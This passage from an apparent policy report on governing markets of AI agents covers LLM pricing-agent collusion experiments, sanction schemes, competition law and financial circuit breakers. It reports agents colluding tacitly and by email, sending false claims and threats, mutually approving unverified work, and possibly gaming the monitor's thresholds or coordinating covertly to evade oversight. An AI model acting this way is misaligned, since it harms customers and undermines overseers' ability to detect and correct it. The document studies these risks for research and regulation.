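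One proposal is to have several independent overseers with the authority to investigate and intervene. This would make oversight harder to capture, but each overseer would need access to the market's records, and someone would have to appoint and pay them. Security standards can also be captured, since companies can influence the committees that write them. But capture is more dangerous in a market whose operator can change every participant's payoffs at once.

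### Leaving for another market

A marketplace that requires a stake of 2,000 may lose business to one that requires none. Dishonest owners have the most reason to leave, but honest ones may also leave if locking up the money costs too much. *Virtual Agent Economies* likewise treats the boundary between the agent economy and the human one as a collective-action problem, because no single actor controls how permeable it is.

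Whether the stricter market survives depends on who suffers the harm. Buyers who fear fraud have good reason to prefer a market where sellers have something to lose, and sellers will follow the buyers. Shoppers may likewise move to a marketplace that keeps prices competitive. But if the harm falls on outsiders, such as a public office flooded with applications, buyers and sellers may prefer the laxer market.

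In that case, the rule needs to be legally binding. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions proposals to make transactions with unregistered agents illegal, and *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for international coordination so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. Neither would be easy to enforce, because agents can move between countries with almost no effort.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

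A penalty can't take more from a business than it owns. Suppose a company with $5 million in assets runs an agent that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so a $100,000 precaution that removes the risk is well worth it for society. But the company can lose at most $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $5,000. Unless it cares about more than money, it will skip the precaution, even if it knows a court would hold it responsible.

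Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. Tomašev and colleagues suggest premiums that depend on an agent's role and risk. An insurer that expected $1 million of damage would charge at least that much or insist on the precaution. However, insurers have little experience from which to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and they too can run out of money. Payment also cannot undo a disaster that kills many people, and an owner's losses may not deter an agent with its own harmful goals.

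The market-design view has to rely on decision rules here. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes barriers between parts of the market, limits that take effect when a group of agents suddenly becomes more capable, and emergency powers to disable dangerous tools. It would also require agents to pass safety checks before they enter the market. A market operator would enforce this requirement, but security engineers would have to write most of the checks.

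## What experiments with markets of AI agents show

The two views lead to different predictions about agents that collude. If the fault lies in each agent, telling every agent not to collude should stop it, but if the fault lies in the payoffs, only changing the payoffs will. Researchers can test this by simulating a market, changing only the instructions or only the payoffs, and running it again.

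### Collusion without messages

The main experiment uses a model that the economist Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output.

If the rival makes q units, a firm that makes x units earns x × (90 − q − x), which is largest when x is half of 90 − q. In equilibrium, both firms choose this way, so each makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 30 × (40 − 10) = 900.

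The firms would earn more if each made only 22.5 units. The price would be 55 and each would earn 22.5 × 45 = 1,012.5. Together they would gain 225, but customers would lose 787.5, because they would pay 15 more for each of 45 units and go without another 15 they would have bought at the lower price.

Each firm is tempted to cheat. If one makes 33.75 units while the other sticks to 22.5, the price is 43.75 and the cheat earns about 1,139, which is about 127 more than from colluding. Suppose the other firm responds by making 30 units from then on. The cheat then earns at most 900 a round, 112.5 less than from colluding. If each round counts for δ times as much as the one before, these later losses are worth 112.5 × δ/(1 − δ) today. They match or exceed the gain when δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1.125, so collusion holds if δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

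A firm that values next month's profit almost as much as this month's easily passes that threshold. This collusion requires no attacker or breach, since each firm sets only its own output and responds to a public price. Collusion is harder with more rivals, but still possible if the firms are patient. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.57 for three firms and 0.72 for eight.

### One market under three sets of rules

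In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), LLM agents running firms that sold several products divided the market between them. *Institutional AI* repeats the version with two firms and two products. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the $40 product is different for each firm. The agents can't message each other. They see prices, quantities and profits from the last 30 rounds, and keep written notes on strategy.

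The experiment compares three conditions. In the first, the agents try to maximise long-run profit. In the second, each prompt also contains a notice that prohibits colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warns that someone may be monitoring. In the third, software enforces a public set of rules, which the paper calls a governance graph.

1. Before the first round, the software publishes a file that lists every status a firm can have, every permitted change of status and every penalty. A firm can be active, warned, fined, suspended or credited.
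2. At the start of each round, every agent reads a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover. It then chooses its quantities, which the software never alters.
3. A program called the Oracle checks the public market data for four signs of collusion: firms changing output in step, quantities that stay unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It applies fixed thresholds and doesn't use a language model.
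4. If the Oracle opens a case, the published policy selects a change of status. A second program, the Controller, makes the change only if the graph permits it. An active firm gets a warning. If the problem persists, the firm is liable to fines and, as a last resort, suspension for a period such as five rounds.
5. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
6. Warnings and suspensions expire. Two clean rounds can earn a fined firm a credit, which lowers its fine by one level.
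7. The software records every case and penalty in a log that nobody can rewrite.

In the one-product example above, even the lowest fine would take about 354 of a colluding firm's profit of 1,012.5 per round. Colluding adds only 112.5 a round, so it would become unprofitable if the firm were fined in just under a third of rounds.

### What the sanctions achieved

The agents used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three markets paired a model with itself and three paired different models. Each of the six markets ran 15 times under each condition, giving 90 runs per condition.

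The main measures test for market division. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a product, which is 0.5 when two firms share sales equally and 1 when one firm has them all. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. *Institutional AI* compares both with their values at the competitive equilibrium and combines them into a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

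| Measure | No governance | Prohibition in the prompt | Rule graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

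The rule graph lowered the mean tier by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no governance, and by 1.21 compared with the prohibition. Researchers usually call effects above 0.8 large. The tier fell in all six markets. If each market were equally likely to move either way, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time.

The prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but the tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. This seems to conflict with Keppo and colleagues' finding that an instruction against collusion brought prices close to cost. Perhaps dividing a market is harder to recognise as collusion than raising a price. A firm with a cost advantage in one product should make more of it even when it competes honestly, so an agent may not see specialisation as a violation. But Chen and colleagues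 cite evidence that reasoning models have also colluded on prices after researchers told them not to. Marketplace operators therefore can't rely on such instructions, though they may help.

The rule graph issued 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions across the 90 runs, and it acted in all but nine of them. By round 25, one firm using GPT-5 Mini had paid more than $3,000 and faced a penalty of 100% of its profits, but it still had no clean rounds.

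### A cartel that would score zero

A calculation with the demand figures from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* shows an important weakness in the measures. The price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the firms make of it. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and about 27 of the other, and both products sell for about $63.

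If the firms divide the market completely, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and charges $70. Concentration is then 1, or 86% above the competitive level, which is severe collusion. If each firm instead makes 30 units of both products, the price is still $70, but the firms share both markets equally. *Institutional AI* would put this market in tier 0, although customers are paying the monopoly price. Each firm would earn $1,500 a round, compared with about $1,444 under competition.

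The Oracle might still flag the identical quantities. But the rule graph's notices included the advice to "diversify across commodities", and an agent that followed it would lower its tier whether or not customers benefited. Firms' profits were about 16% lower than without governance. This is consistent with more competition, but the firms had also paid fines.

The large effect sizes show that the rule graph changed the behaviour it targeted, but they are weaker evidence that it restored competition. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, but it didn't train agents to do so. A better test would reward agents for their profits after fines over many markets, then measure the prices customers pay.

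### When penalties don't work

Later experiments cast doubt on whether sanctions work as well on other agents. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran 79 simulations of a town whose residents could talk, work and vote, and also steal, intimidate, punch and burn buildings. All the agents used the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier town of Grok agents had been especially violent.

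When software blocked every criminal action before it took effect, agents attempted 341 crimes across 18 runs and completed none. Punishing agents afterwards was much less effective. In one study, a single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes in each run and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, offenders typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time. Some also targeted the residents who had reported them.

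This is a narrow test of deterrence because the main offender's instructions rewarded conflict, though other agents did seem to commit fewer crimes when punishment was more certain. The experiment also involved no market. Harmful actions are much harder to block in advance in a market, because software can recognise a punch from the action alone but can't tell from a $20 price alone whether it is competitive or collusive.

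*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested a penalty on collusion that had already begun. Two agents checked each other's work under a rule that neither could satisfy, and they earned a reward if the work passed. They learned to approve each other's unverified work. Many continued after learning that the reward had stopped, and a penalty had no significant effect. The models included GPT-6 Luna, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

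In *Institutional AI*, by contrast, the rules were in force from the first round, and the first sanction took effect around round five. Timing may explain part of the difference, though the tasks also differed. Cahyono did find that erasing the agents' memory ended the collusion, as did repairing the fault that had made honest approval impossible. A retailer could clear its pricing agent's notes, but the agent may learn to collude again if the payoffs haven't changed.

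The effects of some interventions also depend heavily on the model. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez) compared logging prices, asking an agent to revise its price and vetoing the price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under all three interventions. A marketplace doesn't choose its sellers' models, so it would need an enforcement method that works on all of them.

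Rules can still influence how agents behave. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) reports 33,924 simulated games with seven populations of models, in which only the rules for allocating consequences varied and the agents, objectives and task stayed the same. The groups behaved differently when those rules changed, but which rules work is still an open question.

### Agents that can send each other messages

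Allowing agents to communicate makes collusion quicker and more obvious. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that had the same costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one still matched each other's public prices to the penny. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers with a communication channel sometimes formed a cartel immediately, though their instructions did not mention collusion or cooperation.

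*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied a richer market called Vending-Bench Arena. Several agents, usually four, each run a vending business at the same location for a simulated year. They start with $500, pay $2 a day, buy stock, set prices and can email each other. Their instructions neither encourage nor forbid collusion or deception. In one email, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that the same model wrote in another test that its price coordination had "worked".

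Li and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years and 13 models. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or collusion. Every simulation contained at least one misaligned email. Only about a fifth of the misaligned emails, or roughly 2.6% of all emails, concerned collusion, while about two-thirds made false factual claims. The collusion figures omit agents that simply match each other's prices, because Li and colleagues never count independent pricing as misaligned.

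Most of the false claims were about actions the agent said it had taken. Of these, 137 were about payments, all of which the agent could have checked in its bank records. Another 70 were about transfers of goods, which the agent had no tool to confirm. Whether the agents were lying or confused, a marketplace could prevent much of the harm by showing both sides a verified record of payments and deliveries, which is much closer to a security control than to a rule about incentives.

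An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if one of the last five emails from the other agent was misaligned. Low stock raised the odds by a similar amount, though this result weakened when other models classified the emails. More capable models were not more likely to exploit weaker ones. Misaligned emails became less common over the year, for reasons that are still unclear.

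Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, from 2025, instead studies shoppers and sellers. Assistant agents search for and buy from agents that represent businesses, and researchers score the transactions for welfare, manipulation, search efficiency and bias. The assistants strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. Businesses in such a market have a reason to invest in speed over quality, much as traders do on a continuous stock exchange. A marketplace could remove this advantage by collecting offers for a minute and presenting them together.

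### Trading on behalf of real people

Anthropic also had agents trade books on behalf of 201 real people in Project Swap, which Hitzig and colleagues reported in September 2026. Chen and colleagues report that the participants scored 0.55 out of a possible 0.89, based on their own rankings of the books. About 85% of this shortfall arose because the agents represented people's preferences imprecisely. Everything else, including the trading, accounted for only about 0.05 points.

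Testing a single agent could therefore have revealed the main problem in that market, so a poor outcome in a market of agents isn't always a population-level failure. The result doesn't show that collusion is rare, because people exchanging books have much less to gain from it than rival retailers do.

In Project Deal, Anthropic's earlier experiment with its employees' belongings, Claude Opus sold a bicycle for $65 and the weaker Claude Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale of 1 to 7.

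The rules of a market can change how much it matters which model represents someone. In their simulated prediction market, Chen and colleagues compared principals represented by Claude Sonnet with others represented by Haiku. When the market paid its monitor for new evidence, Sonnet's principals earned 12.5 units more per episode than Haiku's. When it paid for each report, the gap was 2.9 units, which was not clearly different from zero.

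### Do the results carry over to real markets?

In most real markets, firms enter and leave, sign contracts, know different things about their customers and sell products that aren't identical. *Institutional AI* includes almost none of this. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, finds that most evidence on collusion comes from simulations and that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market.

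The field evidence is better for older pricing software. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations. After stations adopted algorithmic pricing, margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three stations. Markets with two stations showed no such increase if only one adopted it. This suggests that the interaction between the algorithms mattered, not just the quality of the software. However, Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing, and the algorithms were not language models.

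Collusion may fall when sellers use different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), markets with four firms were less collusive when each firm used a model from a different developer. Two firms using a GPT model were enough to stop prices from settling. But with some mixtures of the other three models, prices converged as reliably as when every firm used the same model, and *Institutional AI* found that mixed pairs colluded about as much as matched pairs. Mixing models helps only if the mix includes one that disrupts collusion, and a marketplace can't count on having one.

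*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that whether high prices last depends on how a seller deploys its agent, as well as on the model and its prompt. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse two sellers that rely on one model whose developer keeps retraining it. In their theory, retraining changes the model's tendency to recommend high prices, an effect that a short experiment with a fixed model can't capture.

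Better models don't seem to solve the problem of collusion. Fish and colleagues' result held with GPT-5.2. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) also found tacit collusion with a very small reasoning model, even though the agents initially believed that prices should be near the competitive level. The evidence on remedies is older. *Institutional AI* used small, fast models from 2025, and stronger ones might respond more sensibly to fines or find ways around the Oracle. Developers rarely publish relevant tests. Anderson found in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' reports on their new models, apart from some basic tests for one Claude model.

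Agents that adapt to an enforcer may also become harder to monitor. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents not to discuss prices openly could encourage them to coordinate in other ways, such as through the timing or exact size of their bids. Reading an agent's reasoning isn't a reliable alternative. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which the model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price.

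### A market rule or a security control?

The rule graph is a market rule because it binds every firm and makes collusion less profitable. But it also relies on tools familiar to security engineers: monitoring, a tamper-evident log and a program that checks whether each penalty is authorised.

*Guardrails Between Agents* shows that a signed record of agents' actions has no effect without a rule that uses it. When the software signed every action but did nothing else with the record, crime stayed at its earlier level. When punishment depended on reports, the signed record made punishment more certain by proving 92% of them, compared with 42% for witnesses alone.

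In one study, a shared record also limited the power of the enforcer. The agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the town. When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When every organisation checked the shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in 10 runs. The researchers were testing a protocol they had designed themselves, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their code and data. They didn't let the agents attack the protocol.

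Preventing some harms requires no judgement about intent or competition. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a computer system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with up to 30 requests a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A limit on incoming requests could stop such a flood without fining anyone. It would be both ordinary rate limiting in security engineering and an allocation rule in economics.

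For tacit collusion, the label matters less than authority over the sellers, which a marketplace has and a seller's own security team lacks.

### What competition law prohibits

Competition law is easy to apply to agents that agree on prices in writing. In the United States, price-fixing agreements between competitors are illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act even if they fail. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union treats them as restrictions of competition "by object", so authorities don't have to prove that prices rose. The law is much harder to apply to agents that set prices without any contact.

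| What happens | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers' agents agree on prices by email | Illegal under Section 1 | Illegal under Article 101 |
| One agent proposes a price and nobody accepts | No agreement under Section 1, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat an invitation to collude as unfair competition | Possibly illegal if a competitor receives the proposal, stays silent and keeps trading |
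| Sellers use the same pricing software | Illegal if they conspire through it | Illegal if it serves an agreement or concerted practice |
| Agents match public prices without contact | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |

Under EU law, a "concerted practice" is coordination that falls short of an agreement but still requires some contact between the firms. The operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking system, sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it. A notice that a marketplace sends to every pricing agent could create the same problem for sellers. However, firms are allowed to adapt independently to what they see their competitors do, and this covers most of what happens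 in the Cournot example.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms can't escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming an algorithm, because the algorithm remains under their control. This settles who is responsible, but only where the pricing is already illegal. Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, can also apply to several firms that together dominate a market. But the Commission would have to prove both the joint dominance and an abuse, and a high price alone is rarely enough.

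US courts have also resisted treating the choice of software as collusion. In 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. California now goes further than federal law. Its AB 325, in effect since January 2026, makes it illegal to coerce someone into adopting the prices that a shared pricing algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts that rule out independent action by the firms. But when agents merely observe each other's prices, there is no coercion or obvious conspiracy.

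The gap is narrower where an authority can intervene in a market without proving that anyone broke the law. Britain has this power, and Germany gave its Federal Cartel Office a similar one in 2023. After investigating a sector, the office can order remedies for a serious and persistent disruption of competition. Such remedies resemble market design more than prosecution, because they are meant to change how the market works.

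Other proposals would regulate agents before they enter a market. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, want firms to disclose the prompts of their pricing agents and test the agents in simulations. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues for certifying agents before they make market decisions. Both would give regulators evidence they lack today, but a harmless-looking prompt can still cause collusion. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly innocuous phrases changed how much prices rose, and traced part of the effect to agents' concern about starting a price war.

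Certifying one agent would also reveal little about how it behaves with agents it wasn't tested against. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) notes that it is hard to attribute coordination to a particular agent, and that owners can easily copy or modify their agents. A regulator would therefore have to test an agent against a range of likely rivals and decide which later changes require a new test. A seller whose agent passed could still end up in a collusive market if a competitor switched to a different model, even if the seller changed nothing.

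## How financial regulation divides firm controls from market rules

For over a decade, financial regulators have dealt with trading algorithms that work properly on their own but cause problems when they interact. They regulate both the firms that run the algorithms and the exchanges where the algorithms trade, which makes automated trading the closest working precedent for governing agent populations. Many of the rules respond to two kinds of failure, each with a well-known example.

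### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published the official report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account of the crash and adds its own analysis of the trades.

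The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company hedged shares it owned by starting an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

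Volume was a poor guide to how much anyone wanted to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume tries to sell 900 in the next. If volume rises eightfold, roughly as it did that afternoon, the program tries to sell 7,200, even if traders are just passing the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, did much of this back-and-forth trading. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

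Some firms bought futures and sold the matching shares to profit from the price gap, which carried the selling into the stock market. By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

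The pause did not protect individual shares. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level, and these orders found few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were priced at least 60% away from the share's 2:40 price. Exchanges later cancelled those trades, but an investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to accept the loss.

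No single trader's malfunction explains the crash. The fund's program and the stop-loss orders both worked as instructed. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available buy orders ahead of slower traders. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) likewise found "no one culprit".

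The fund could have set a minimum price, which would probably have helped. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had also placed large orders that day that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. But the same sale and fake orders might have passed without a crash on a day with more buyers.

### Knight Capital

Two years later, a malfunction at a single firm, the large US broker Knight Capital, did cause a disaster. Knight had left an unused function in the software that sent its orders to exchanges, and a 2005 change had broken that function. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on August 1, some customer orders triggered the broken function, which didn't detect when an order had been filled and so kept sending more.

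The SEC (2013) found that Knight sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. The firm ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It lost more than $460 million.

Ordinary controls could have stopped this. Knight had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving its software with those coming in, though the software was sending out nearly 19,000 for each one it received. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. The SEC criticised Knight's annual review for mostly listing existing controls and confirming that they worked, instead of assessing what would happen if the software malfunctioned. An auditor who checks an AI agent against a list of controls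 could easily make the same mistake.

Knight already had a strong incentive to prevent the accident, because it bore the trading loss itself. Its $12 million penalty was tiny by comparison. In the Flash Crash, much of the harm fell on investors who had no part in the fund's sale.

### Rules for the firm and rules for the venue

The main US rule for firms is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, of November 2010. It requires a broker to control its own risk checks and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule, so having the rule in force did not guarantee compliance.

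The EU regulates trading firms and trading venues separately. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of July 19, 2016, usually called RTS 6, covers firms that trade by algorithm, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, covers trading venues. US exchanges halt trading under shared rules, and *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page for investors, gives the current thresholds.

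| Rule | Who or what it covers | What it requires | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15c3-5 | US brokers with market access | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous or duplicated | Each broker sets its own limits |
| RTS 6 | EU firms that trade by algorithm | Limits on order prices, sizes and messages; a "kill" function that cancels all open orders | Alerts within 5 seconds; stress tests at twice the six-month peak |
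| RTS 7 | EU trading venues | Vet members, limit their orders per second, halt or constrain trading automatically | Capacity for twice the five-year peak in messages; each venue sets its halt thresholds |
| US price bands | Each US share | Block trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes | Bands of 5%, 10% or 20% for most shares; a five-minute pause if the price stays at the band for 15 seconds |
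| US market-wide halts | All US share trading | Stop trading when the S&P 500 falls far below the previous day's close | 15 minutes at 7% and at 13%; the rest of the day at 20% |

Trading halts when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close, though the first two halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. According to an SEC notice, the thresholds before 2013 were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell about 9% at its lowest point in the Flash Crash, so the old rule did not halt trading.

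The firm rules closely fit Knight's failure but would have helped less in the Flash Crash, because a limit on each order's price is usually set relative to the current market price. A program that sells slightly below the last price can pass the check every time while the market falls a long way. The venue rules suit the Flash Crash better than Knight's failure. Price bands might have limited how far Knight's orders moved some shares, but Knight could have kept buying unwanted shares within the bands. A cap on each member's orders per second would have been more useful.

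RTS 6 requires a firm to test that its algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading and will keep working in a stressed market. RTS 7 requires the trading venue to provide a place for these tests, which can be a simulation of a disorderly market. An agent marketplace could do the same, so that its sellers wouldn't have to guess which rivals to test against. However, the venue only has to collect a declaration that each member firm ran the tests, and doesn't have to judge whether they were adequate.

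Separate rules cover operational security. In the United States, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing agencies and some large alternative trading systems to keep their technology secure, resilient and able to handle the load. It doesn't cover brokers in general, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* noted when the rule was still a proposal. The EU includes security requirements in both of its regulations. Firms must control access to their systems and run yearly penetration tests, and both firms and venues must report serious security breaches to the authorities.

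These duties closely match the security standards for AI agents described earlier. They support the other rules, since a halt is of little use if an intruder can switch it off. But even perfect security against outsiders would not have prevented either failure, because no intruder caused them.

### Whether halts work

The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging, but it is only one event, and prices might have recovered without it. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses, each followed by an auction, because a pause ends the race to trade first and gives buyers time to return. They oppose taxes or fees on high-frequency traders, arguing that these firms would pass the cost on, mostly to the least technically capable investors. Marketplaces that charge agents for interactions might have the same problem.

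A trading halt can also encourage the panic it is supposed to prevent. Suppose a fund needs cash today and the index is down 6%. Without a halt rule, the fund might wait for a better price. If a rule halts trading when the index is down 7%, waiting could leave the fund unable to sell, so it sells now and pushes the index closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices become much more volatile near the threshold that triggers a trading halt, along with market data that support the model. MIT Sloan reports that a circuit breaker also generally lowers share prices in the model.

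China had the worst experience with market-wide circuit breakers. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market hit both thresholds on January 4 and again on January 7, and the regulator then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. Circuit breakers can also interact badly with price limits on individual shares. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares with their own price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings on prices became six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

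Other evidence is more favourable to circuit breakers. The US market-wide halts, last used in 1997, took effect four times in March 2020. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders held back just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. The association has an interest in the result, but Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, also found that trading slowed near the threshold.

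Clapham's result was the same whether or not the exchange disclosed its limits, which is relevant to Tomašev and colleagues' proposal to hide some of the triggers in agent markets. Regulators also disagree about secrecy. The US publishes its thresholds, while RTS 7 lets venues keep theirs confidential.

*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus in the older research either. Studies of Taiwanese and Korean shares found a magnet effect, but a study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to reverse. The question is hard to settle partly because market-wide halts are rare and happen on terrible days, and nobody can observe the same day without the halt.

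Simulations avoid this problem. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that price limits and trading halts prevented a fall about equally well when they had the same settings. But with the price limit, sell orders piled up just above the lowest permitted price. Real prices often fall for good reasons, and then a halt may only postpone the fall.

The details of a trading halt's design probably matter a great deal. China's second threshold for halting trading was only two percentage points beyond the first, so after one halt traders had good reason to fear another. A threshold that suits calm markets may also trigger very often in a crisis. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that 1.4% of shares listed on the two main US exchanges had individual trading pauses in January 2020, and over 28% did in March.

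### What agent markets lack

| What a stock exchange has | A marketplace for agents | The open internet |
|---|---|---|
| A venue that every order passes through | Yes, for deals made on it | No |
| Members who must meet entry conditions | If the operator requires them | No |
| One measurable price for each share | For standard goods, but not for most other outcomes | Rarely |
| A record of who did what, and in what order | If the operator keeps one | Only in pieces, held by many companies |
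| Someone who can stop all activity | The operator, on its own platform | No |
| The power to cancel trades | Sometimes, through refunds | Rarely |

A market circuit breaker works because everyone can see the price and a sudden 7% fall is unusual. Pricing agents that collude produce a steady price, which would never trigger a halt. A circuit breaker would suit the overloaded booking site described earlier much better, because its operator can count requests and stop accepting them at a set rate. The circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agent economies are therefore more promising against floods and cascades than against bad equilibria such as collusion.

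Halting an agent also causes more problems than halting a share trade, which either happens or doesn't. A travel-booking agent might have paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market, and agents would need a similar requirement for half-finished tasks.

A marketplace operator can stop trading only on its own platform. In 2010 the pause in futures trading did not protect individual shares, and US exchanges now coordinate their market-wide halts. Competing agent marketplaces have no comparable arrangement, so agents shut out of one could keep trading on another. On the open internet, a payment company or a model supplier could cut off its own customers, but no single company could halt everyone.

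The records help people learn from failures. Kirilenko and colleagues could separate the high-frequency traders' part in the crash from everyone else's because the exchange's data showed the account behind every trade and the sequence of trades within each second. RTS 6 goes further and requires a firm to know which algorithm sent each order. Few websites could identify the agents that visit them in as much detail. Researchers also need access to the records, and the CFTC stopped giving academics access to the data after the first version of the paper appeared.

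### What financial authorities have said about AI

Financial authorities have begun to apply both kinds of rule to AI. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in a December 2025 report that AI agents may act beyond their authority and that their decisions can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms monitor agents' access, record their actions and decide where a person must approve them. This advice applies to each firm separately, much like the security guidance for agents in other industries.

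In an April 2025 assessment of market-wide risks, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. It also said a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

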